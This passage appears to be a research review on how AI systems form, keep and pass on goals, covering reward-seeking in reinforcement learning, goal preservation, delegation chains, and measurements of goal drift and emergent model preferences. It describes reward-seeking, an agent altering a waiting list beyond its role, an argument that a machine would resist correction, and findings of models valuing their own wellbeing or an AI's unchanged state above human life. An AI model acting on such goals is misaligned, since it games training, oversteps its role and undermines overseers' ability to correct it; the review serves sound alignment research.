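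If the rewards don't determine which objective the model ends up with, other factors might, such as its initial weights or how simple each objective is to represent. Dennett would deny that anything has to determine it. But Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser by the objective explicitly represented inside it. On their definition, there is a fact about which objective the model has, and someone who understood the weights well enough could find it.

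Developers can rule out some unintended goals by varying the training, but not the goal of getting reward. If they put the coin in different places, an agent that always runs right will miss it, but a model that aims to get reward, whatever developers are rewarding, will still do well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that score as well as possible in training, and gives it no special status among them. It adds that such motivations are far from certain to arise, partly because developers can adjust training so that the motivations they want score nearly as well.

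### What spreads during training

The behaviours that two goals produce rarely earn exactly the same reward, and small differences build up over many rounds of training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to work out how the average of a trait changes in an evolving population. In its simplest form, the change equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. In training, the model's possible responses take the place of organisms, and reward takes the place of offspring. A trait spreads as long as responses that have it tend to earn more than responses that lack it, even if the trait doesn't cause the reward and the developers never thought of it.

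The paper illustrates this with a small simulation. The reward, which was the same in every run, depended only on a hidden measure of how good each action was. The experimenters varied how common a trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. Traits spread if they correlated with good actions and declined if they correlated with bad ones, although no trait appeared in the reward.

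The same thing could happen with computing time. Suppose developers train an agent on 100 tasks. Extra computing time raises its success rate from 40% to 60% on 80 of them and does nothing for the other 20, and the developers deduct 5 points whenever the agent uses it. On each of the 80 tasks, the agent gains 20 points and pays 5, leaving 15. On each of the 20, it pays 5 for nothing. Compared with an agent that never seeks extra time, one that always does so gains on average

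(80 × 15 − 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 11 points.

Training will therefore make the agent more likely to seek extra time. If the agent doesn't distinguish between the tasks, it will also become more likely to do so on the 20 where seeking extra time lowers the score.

An agent that sought extra time only on the 80 tasks where it helped would gain 15 points on each and lose nothing on the other 20, for an average gain of 12 points per task. That is only one point more than it would average by always seeking extra time, so it may learn to recognise the 20 exceptions late or never. If extra time helped on just 25 of the 100 tasks, the gains and losses from always seeking it would cancel out.

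How quickly the behaviour spreads depends on how common it already is. If a share p of the agent's attempts involve seeking extra time, the covariance is p × (1 − p) × 11. That is 2.75 when half the attempts involve it and about 0.11 when one in a hundred does, so in this simple model the behaviour starts out spreading about 25 times more slowly in the second case. If no attempt involves it, the covariance is zero and the behaviour can't spread. So a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics in this setting, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that rewards can only act on motivations the model has tried out.

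Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One such pressure may be the variety of the training. The blog post *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Simple arithmetic shows why this might be so. If developers divide 10,000 attempts evenly among ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 1,000 attempts. If they divide them among 1,000 kinds, that trick can be reinforced in only ten, while a strategy that helps with every kind can still be reinforced in all 10,000.

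The post bases its hypothesis on a toy mathematical model. In this model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start, and each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor. If real training works the same way, adding variety to stop an agent from merely running to the right would also make reward-seeking more likely.

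These calculations are about traits, which need not be goals. An agent that adds a request for computing time to every task may have only a habit. It has a goal if it finds other ways to get the time when the request fails. If it does this even on the 20 tasks where it could tell that extra time is useless, the goal no longer looks instrumental, because a planner would not have sought extra time for those tasks.

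The figures in the computing-time example are invented, and if the developers deducted 17 points instead of 5, always seeking extra time would lose a point on average and training would discourage it. Theory can show that an unassigned goal is possible and whether a given kind of training would encourage or discourage it, but not how often real training has the features that produce one. To find that out, researchers have to measure behaviour and rewards in actual training runs, and Apollo Research designed its framework with such measurements in mind. Even if ambitious goals rarely form, that might not be very reassuring, because, as Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out, one might need to arise only once if the copy of the model that acquired it could pass it on to others.

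### Whether a machine would keep its final goal

Bostrom argued that once a machine has a final goal, it has a reason to keep it. An agent judges its options by the goals it has now. If it lets those goals change, it will work for something else in the future and will probably achieve less of what it wants now. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will revise its instrumental goals when it learns something useful. Bostrom thought that for software, the reason to keep a final goal was in a sense even more basic than the reason to survive, because a copy with the same goals could carry on the work.

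If he is right, a machine is unlikely to reason its way out of the final goal its developers give it, but it also has a reason to resist correction if they give it the wrong one. His argument is about what an agent would choose, though, and in NARS an original goal can lose its influence without any decision to abandon it, because newer goals compete with it for the system's attention.

Bostrom allowed for exceptions, in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might become compassionate because it already wanted to. It might drop part of a goal that took more storage than its likely importance justified. In each case, the change serves the agent's existing goals. People are harder to explain this way. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to love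 the child for its own sake, even though she doesn't much like children now. Bostrom suggested that she might already value becoming a person who cares about someone in that way.

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Wolfhart Totschnig (2020) objects that the usual argument that an AI's final goal would stay fixed rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are. Engineers call a self-driving car autonomous because it can carry out a fixed purpose without human guidance. Philosophers generally use the word in a stronger sense, to mean deciding for oneself what to aim at, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. Totschnig argues that an AI system could be autonomous in this stronger sense. If it develops a general understanding of the world and of itself, as people do, it may well change its final goal as a result. He claims only that nobody can rule out this possibility, and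 he does not claim that anyone could build such a system today.

A machine built in the Middle Ages might have had the final goal of keeping its patients' four humours in balance. If it then studied physiology and discovered that the body has no such humours, it couldn't protect its old goal by carrying on as before, because there would be nothing to balance. It might aim for healthy patients instead, or for stable blood chemistry, or it might give up medicine. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent whose basic concepts change might translate its old goal into its new concepts. But the old goal doesn't fully determine the translation. If the machine settled on health, people could disagree about whether it had formed a new goal or understood its old one better.

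Bostrom's argument requires a goal to be a standard that stays the same while the agent's beliefs change, so that the agent can tell which changes would preserve the goal. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This thesis makes it natural to think of goals as separate from beliefs, but it doesn't show that a particular machine's goal would stay the same as the machine grew more intelligent. Totschnig's argument, by contrast, requires at least some goals to depend on how an agent understands the world, so that a large enough change in that understanding changes the goal.

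Both may be right, but about different goals. One of Bostrom's hypothetical machines wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and few discoveries would change what that involves. A machine that wants people to live well could learn much more that changes how it understands its goal. Redwood Research raises a less exotic possibility, in which a model that learned to seek reward during training finds that this makes little sense once people are using it. The model still has its goal but has nothing to do in pursuit of it, and thinking about what to do instead might lead it to a more ambitious goal.

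## Theories of how goals pass between people, organisations and machines

The theories so far explain how a goal might form inside a single machine. But most of the goals people and machines pursue day to day come from others, such as a manager, a customer or another program. In the 1990s, researchers designing programs that share work tried to define precisely what taking on another's goal involves.

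Falcone and Castelfranchi base their theory in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* on delegation and adoption. A person delegates when she needs or likes something that another agent does and includes it in her own plan. The other agent adopts her goal when it has that goal because she does, and only for as long as she does. Either can happen without the other. If I leave snow on a shared path because I expect my neighbour to clear it, I have weakly delegated the job to him, even if he doesn't know I am relying on him. Strict delegation requires an agreement in which the helper knows the other person is relying on it, accepts the task and makes a commitment to her to do it.

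Delegation also varies in how much it leaves open. A person can specify every action, or name only the result and let the helper work out how to achieve it. Falcone and Castelfranchi thought some openness was unavoidable, because people often don't know enough about the circumstances the helper will face. But a helper that chooses its own means also forms instrumental goals that the person never mentioned.

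### A chain of three

Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that delegation can produce a plan that nobody knows in full. For example, Nadia has to speak at a conference in Lisbon on Monday morning, and she tells her AI assistant to get her there by Sunday night. The assistant decides that she should fly, and tells a second program, a booking assistant, to buy a seat for under €200 on a flight that lands before ten on Sunday evening. The booking assistant doesn't know about the conference, and Nadia doesn't know which flights it is comparing.

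Now the organisers move the conference online, and Nadia no longer wants to go to Lisbon. By the definition of adoption, the assistant should drop its goal, and the booking assistant should then drop its own. But the booking assistant can go only by what it believes about the assistant's goals, so if the assistant doesn't pass on the news, it will buy the ticket. Its goal remains after the reason for it has gone, much as a derived goal can in Wang's NARS, except that here the lost connection is between two systems rather than within one.

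A helper can also depart from its task to be more helpful. Falcone and Castelfranchi call it literal help if the booking assistant only buys the flight, and over-help if it also reserves a taxi from the airport. If it instead books a train that arrives at the same time, it gives critical help, because it achieves the result by a different plan. In hyper-critical help, it would act on an unmentioned interest of the traveller's, and might buy nothing. For that it would need to know why she was travelling, which the assistant left out when it passed on the task. Longer chains will tend to make this worse, unless each agent passes on the purpose along with the task.

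Falcone and Castelfranchi expected conflicts even when a helper only wants to help. It may change one part of a plan and disrupt another, or do something its role doesn't entitle it to do. Bird's agent in Melbourne exceeded its role when he asked about the waiting list and it altered the list. However, their theory covers only conflicts between the helper and the person who delegates to it, so it doesn't cover the stranger who lost a reservation. They also deliberately left out helpers with goals of their own.

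### Where a chain begins

If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would go back for ever. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, start the chain with motivations, which are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about. Greed is a motivation, not a goal, but it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. They call an agent autonomous if it has motivations and can generate goals from them. Other agents have only the goals that someone gives them. They use "agent" for anything that serves a goal, so a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee and only an object when it is unused.

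Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, describe how goals spread. An object takes on a goal as soon as someone uses it for something. If Anne is using a cup as a paperweight and Bill wants to drink tea from it, he can try to share it, persuade her to give it up, or take it and risk a quarrel. Bill, unlike the cup, can refuse if someone wants his help moving a table. An autonomous agent adopts a goal only if none of its alternatives would do more for its motivations, and it may abandon the goal later if that changes.

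In the theory, such an agent chooses new goals from a stock of goals it knows about. It scores each possible set of them by how much achieving that set would serve its motivations, given its current goals, and then adds the highest-scoring set to those goals. This makes autonomy more modest than it first seems, because the agent decides for itself what to pursue next but can only choose from the stock, and the theory doesn't explain how a goal gets into the stock.

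On this account, the booking assistant's goal can be traced through the assistant to Nadia's goal of getting to Lisbon, and then to one of her motivations, perhaps ambition. The chain ends there as long as neither program has motivations. But if training gave the assistant a lasting preference for praise, and this preference led it to take on tasks, the preference would seem to meet Luck and d'Inverno's definition of a motivation. Some chains would then begin with the assistant.

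### Goals that change in use

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that tools often alter what their users want. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he used the idea of translation "to give activity back to objects". *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, the version of the argument in his book *Pandora's Hope*, illustrates the idea with two American slogans about guns. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. Latour imagines an angry man who wants revenge but can't get it unaided, so he picks up a gun. He may do exactly what he already meant to do, in which case the gun is only a tool. At the other extreme, the gun may in effect take over. Latour thought it more common for a new goal to appear that matches neither the man's original goal nor the gun's. For example, the man wanted only to injure his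 enemy, but now that he is holding a gun he wants to kill him.

Latour called this change a translation of goals, and he concluded that the actor is the man and the gun together, rather than either one alone. He thought the same of action in general. For example, a newspaper report that a man has flown leaves out the aircraft, the airport and the ticket counter, all of which he needed in order to fly.

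In another of his examples, which the online course provider FutureLearn uses to explain the idea, a speed bump changes a driver's goal from not endangering people to protecting his car's suspension. The driver slows down with either goal, so his behaviour on that street doesn't reveal the change. It would show on a street with children but no bumps, where he would no longer have a reason to slow down.

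One objection is that an object can change someone's goal without having a goal itself. If drivers steer round a speed bump, the bump will do nothing about it, but the council that installed it may put in a wider one. Luck and d'Inverno keep this distinction even though they call a cup an agent, since they say that the cup satisfies a goal without possessing it. Latour might answer that he never credited guns with desires, and that he says objects have goals only in the sense in which engineers say they have functions. But then we can say that the man formed a new goal and that holding the gun helped to cause it, which seems to leave nothing out. This description may not be enough when the tool is an AI agent, which can look for another way when its first attempt fails. If a person and an agent arrive together at an aim that neither started with, it matters which of them would still pursue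 it without the other.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle follow the sociologist Monica Casper in objecting, on political grounds, that attributing agency to things may draw attention away from the people accountable for them. But they think agency is something that people attribute to one another and sometimes to machines, not something that belongs to individuals, so they would also reject the question of whether the goal is really in the man, the gun or the pair.

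### Rules that become ends

Organisations pass many of their goals to their staff as rules. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) explained how an official can end up caring about the rule and forgetting the goal, a process he called the displacement of goals. An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it encourages feelings about doing things correctly that are often stronger than the work requires, just as engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Pensions and promotion by seniority also reward people for keeping to the regulations. Eventually officials apply the rules even where this defeats the rules' purpose. Their devotion to the rules makes the office efficient in general, but inefficient in cases that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee.

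Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition and stayed at a base called Little America.

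The Little America case shows officials applying a rule literally, but it is weaker evidence that they had come to value the rule for its own sake. The naturalisation bureau explained that it had no authority to decide whether Little America was American soil. An official who thought the result was absurd might have made the same decision because he lacked that authority, or to protect his career. One could test an official's motive by offering him a lawful way to make an exception. An official who only feared the consequences would probably take it, while one who valued the rule for its own sake would object.

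If Merton is right, the official has acquired a final goal that nobody assigned to him. Allport's banker, who still longed for the sea, had also acquired one, but nobody rewarded him for it, whereas the office keeps rewarding its staff for following the rules. Merton's explanation therefore predicts that displacement will be worst where careers depend on following procedure. His earlier essay *Social Structure and Anomie* also describes groups with the opposite fault, in which a goal matters so much that people will accept any means of reaching it.

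### Goals that belong to a group

Merton wrote about the goals of individual officials. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can have goals too, including some that most of its members reject. For example, three people run a cooperative shop. They agree that it should open a second shop if it can afford one and there is enough demand, and otherwise not. Their opinions are as follows.

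| | Can we afford it? | Is there enough demand? | Should we open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the shop itself, Ben and Carla defeat the plan. If they vote on the two conditions and act on the results, both conditions pass and the cooperative sets about opening a shop that most of its members oppose. Suppose there is a third condition, such as whether they can find staff, and each member doubts a different one. All three conditions then pass by two votes to one, and the cooperative pursues an aim that none of its members shares.

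The cooperative consists only of three people and a procedure they agreed to follow, but we couldn't predict what it would do just by asking each member whether to open the shop. List (2021) makes this argument more generally in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Economists explain what firms do, and political scientists explain what states do, by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals. List argues that if we can't explain something's behaviour without attributing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. This applies to firms and states, but not to pedestrians who happen to be on the same street, or even to workers on strike, because we can explain their behaviour person by person.

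The argument depends on whether the explanations need group goals. An economist may treat a firm as a single agent only because she doesn't know how its managers reach decisions, and she might stop if she found out. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's view with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist.

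List extends the idea to AI. He counts something as an intentional agent if it has some states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks that firms and robots can both meet these conditions, and suggests that we can regard group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. A company would then be an artificial agent with people among its parts. He adds that computer scientists who study systems of many agents have paid more attention to how the agents interact than to whether the whole system becomes an agent. The cooperative shows why the second question might matter. If Ana, Ben and Carla were AI agents but kept their opinions and voting procedure, the system would still try to open the shop, and someone who examined each agent's goals separately might never find out why.

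### Whose goals count

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two standards for judging an AI system's goals. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that runs it. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. A cooperative can also fail to account for people outside it, for example if its new shop ruins the shop next door, whose owner had no vote.

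In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that keeps people on a social network for as long as possible but also makes them more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed, the system has failed him, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and keeps running it, the system is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is social. The program and its effects could be identical in both cases. The cancelled reservation in Melbourne was likewise a failure of direct alignment if Bird truly didn't want anyone to lose a place, but it would have wronged the stranger just as much if Bird had been delighted.

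Society's goals are harder to identify. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that voting produces no overall ranking for a machine to follow. Korinek and Balwit conclude that a machine can be socially aligned only where people largely agree, for example that saving lives is good. Where people disagree, society may leave the choice to the operator or may first have to settle the conflict through politics.

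They also divide delegation into steps at which a goal can go wrong. The person has to work out what she wants and convey it to the machine, which then has to turn it into suitable actions. In a chain, every link repeats these steps. Nadia's assistant, for example, has to work out what the booking assistant should do and then tell it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects mistakes, then one link works about 86% of the time, two links about 74%, and five links less than half the time.

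Errors of this kind could push a goal in any direction. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects goals to change in a particular direction, and illustrates this with a story he calls speculative. Companies give AI agents tasks with limits such as "don't break the law", and a less scrupulous company tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. Its agents have more options, so they tend to do better, and competitors that don't follow lose ground. After months without serious mistakes, companies stop checking the agents' work, give them vaguer goals and put them in charge of other AIs. Eventually AIs design their own successors. The systems least constrained by their original programmers then improve fastest and depart furthest from what those programmers intended.

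The mechanism resembles the spread of traits during training, but here the competition is between whole systems in use. At first, people are still assigning the goals, because a manager chose to loosen the limit. Unassigned goals come in later, when companies copy an agent because it is profitable and get its other tendencies as well. The direction of change depends on what the market rewards. If fines were large, or customers avoided companies whose agents broke the law, the stricter limit could spread instead. Hendrycks doesn't treat the outcome as fixed, and he recommends both institutions that reward cooperation and constraints on AI agents.

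### What passes from one to another

These accounts disagree about what actually passes when a goal does, and so about what should happen when Nadia cancels her trip.

A goal may pass between people and machines as a representation. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, define goals as mental representations of desired future states. They propose that workplaces keep an explicit record of people's goals that AI systems could read, with each request connected to the broader outcome it serves. The booking assistant could then detect that the ticket no longer had a purpose, if somebody had updated the record. But a person or system can have access to a goal without adopting it. Molinaro and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals an AI had written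 for them, even though the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

For Falcone and Castelfranchi, strict delegation also creates a commitment to a particular person, who can release the helper from it. Nadia's cancellation should therefore end the task as soon as the helper learns of it. In the economic theory that Korinek and Balwit start from, the helper may never adopt the delegator's goal. It has its own goals, and the delegator offers an incentive that makes it worthwhile to serve hers. A human travel agent on commission would still have a reason to sell Nadia the ticket after the conference had moved online. The rules that Merton's official follows come with the job and pass to whoever takes it over, so no single client can cancel them.

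An AI agent may get a goal in several of these ways at once. The booking assistant has a written instruction, but its developers may also have rewarded it in training for completed bookings, and its role in the system may be to book every request it receives. Withdrawing the instruction would not change that role or the effects of the training.

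## Tests for whether a machine has a goal

As long as Nadia wants to go to Lisbon, her booking assistant will buy a ticket whether its goal is to serve her or only to complete bookings. To tell which goal it has, an observer needs to see actions that are more likely under one goal than the other. Suppose the assistant would buy the first ticket it finds under €200, without checking whether another airline is cheaper, 90% of the time if its goal is to complete bookings and 30% of the time if its goal is to serve Nadia. Each such purchase multiplies the odds of the first goal against the second by 90 ÷ 30 = 3, so three independent purchases multiply them by 3³ = 27. An observer who started with even odds should then be about 96% sure that the assistant's goal is to complete bookings.

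But the assistant may have neither goal. It might be trying to finish its tasks quickly (C), in which case it might also buy at once 90% of the time. The three purchases then don't change the odds between A and C, and an observer who never considered C is 96% sure of A even though A may be no more likely than C. The multiplication also assumes that each purchase is separate evidence. If the assistant copies its first purchase, the other two add almost no evidence.

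When different goals would lead to the same acts, experimenters can test between them by changing the circumstances so that the goals lead to different acts, as they do when they move a rat's water. More observations of the same kind won't help. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that experimenters who can design an agent's surroundings could in principle identify its goal this way, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the agent pursues its goal perfectly, which language models don't do.

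### Scores for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. On their account, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we predict its behaviour better by assuming it pursues that outcome than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect systems, they construct a range of imaginary agents that pursue the outcome with different degrees of success and are otherwise as random as possible. They then use whichever of these predicts the real system best. The score is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, entropy being a measure of randomness:

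MEG = max E[ Σ (log p − log 1/n) ]

Here p is the probability that an imaginary agent would make the choice the system made, and n is the number of options. Σ sums over the decisions, E averages over what the system does, and max selects the imaginary agent that best predicts the system's choices.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and approaches it 80% of the time. The best imaginary agent also approaches the cheese 80% of the time, so with natural logarithms its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always approached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, as would any system with respect to an outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always fled from the cheese would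 also score 0.69, because the formula measures only how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident.

If the researcher doesn't know what goal the system might have, she can search a class of possible goals for the one that best predicts its behavior. A goal outside the class still gets no consideration, just like C.

The score can also be high for a habit. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that has only learned to go right scores 0.69. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by considering what a system would do if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets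 worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, trying to go left becomes the better choice, although the cheese is still usually on the right. A mouse that learns of the change and starts trying to go left is an agent by this criterion. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The thermostat also fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning similarly, because the system can't adapt once training ends, but training could have produced a different system. Language models are a less clear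 case. Their weights are also fixed, but a model may change its plan at once if it is told in the prompt that a tool now works differently. If it doesn't, it may be acting out of habit, or it may have failed to process the message.

### Trying hard at an assigned goal

A system can fail at a task because it isn't able to do it or because it isn't really trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

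goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model averages 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

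Everitt and colleagues tested each part of the task separately to find out what a model could achieve by fully using its abilities. Models had to measure simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high with an instrument whose readings varied slightly, so taking several readings gave a better estimate. The experimenters recorded how accurately each model estimated heights when that was its only job, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Most of the eight models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step in building something. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short.

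The models kept roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. These models are now old, but a more important limitation here is that Everitt and colleagues measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. A model that took one reading per block would get the same score whether its goal of building a tall tower was weak or it had also learned in training to keep its answers short.

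### Keeping a goal over a long task

A model may also start out pursuing its assigned goal and gradually drift from it. In their *Technical Report* on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. It couldn't do both, because the profitable stocks were not the clean ones. In one setting, the agent then received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never told it to switch. The drift score compares the agent's purchases with and without this pressure. If it put 80% of its money into stocks that fit its assigned goal when there was no pressure, and 60% when there was, its score would be 0.2.

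After 30 simulated quarters, agents with a plainly worded profit goal had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents with an emissions goal had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

Another setting bears on whether means can outlast their ends, as Wang and Allport thought they could. The system prompt told the agent to make money first, as a means of cutting emissions, and to return to that goal once the fund was large enough. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

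An experiment by Arike and colleagues suggests that agents such as GPT-4o mini were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, which is closer to a habit than to a new final goal, such as valuing money for its own sake. When the researchers replaced an agent's replies in the money-making phase with nonsense sentences, agents that had seen more nonsense were more likely to go wrong afterwards, and those that had drifted most before tended to be the worst affected. Filling the same space with one long meaningless message had much less effect. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, however, so the evidence for copying is only suggestive.

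Newer models resist the pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-quarter test with an explicit profit goal, and every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and asked them to continue the run for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the tests.

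Some of the apparent drift turned out to be misunderstanding. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, GPT-5-mini drifted until the prompt specified that its budget included the stocks it already held. In another test, the experimenters changed the goal in the system prompt partway through, from profits to emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the agent is no longer following its instructions, although only the instructions changed. A drift score measures the distance between instructions and behaviour, so a system that kept its old goal could get the same score as one that had acquired a new goal.

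### Choices that nobody instructed

Drift tests begin with an assigned goal. To look for goals that nobody assigned, researchers can offer a model choices without telling it what to want. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability of each choice.

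They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers such that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. In their version, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are one unit apart and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

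Such numbers might not exist. If a model chose x over y, y over z, and z over x, no set of utilities could fit its choices. If a model tossed a coin for each pair, a quarter of all triples would form such a cycle. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Utilities fit better as models grew larger and more capable. The largest models also chose the outcome with their highest utility more than 60% of the time when they answered open-ended questions.

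The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Its developers presumably intended neither preference. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models they tested.

### Whether the preferences are real

Many critics suspect that the questions create the preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found significant limitations in survey-based tests of a model's cultural values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that forcing a choice between two options can produce artefacts, and that answers then depend heavily on how the question is framed. For instance, a model that always picks the first option has no preference between the outcomes. Averaging over both orders correctly makes it look indifferent.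 But a model with a strong preference for the first option and a slight preference for, say, parrots would still add a small preference for parrots to the results.

Mazeika and colleagues' results survived different phrasings and translation into seven languages, so rewording is a weaker objection than it first appears. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) found that the purpose of the question matters more. Five models made the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. In a related test about countries, rewording significantly changed one model's rankings in 10% of comparisons, and changing the task did so in 37%.

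The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly moved, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks. Mazeika and colleagues likewise found that different models tend to agree on the broad order, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above being in debt. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions with the school essay, but in none with the news article, the Reddit post or no task. So GPT-4o's ten-to-one exchange rate may partly reflect how Mazeika and colleagues asked. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what a user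 writing that kind of text would want.

A model may also have several sets of preferences at once. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict a single model's choices better than one does. If so, an average ranking could fit the model's choices quite well even if the model never uses it.

Even a stable preference might not motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges compared pairs of attempts, one for an outcome the model had ranked high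 and one for an outcome it had ranked low, without knowing which was which. They preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of better work. When the prompt simply urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

I may prefer one charity to another and still write the same essay for either, so this doesn't show that the models had no preferences. But we would expect a goal to affect how well a model works, and this shows that a ranking can fail to do that. However, when the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work got worse, and judges preferred it to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. Some consequences evidently affect how well a model works, though this may be a trained reaction to harmful requests.

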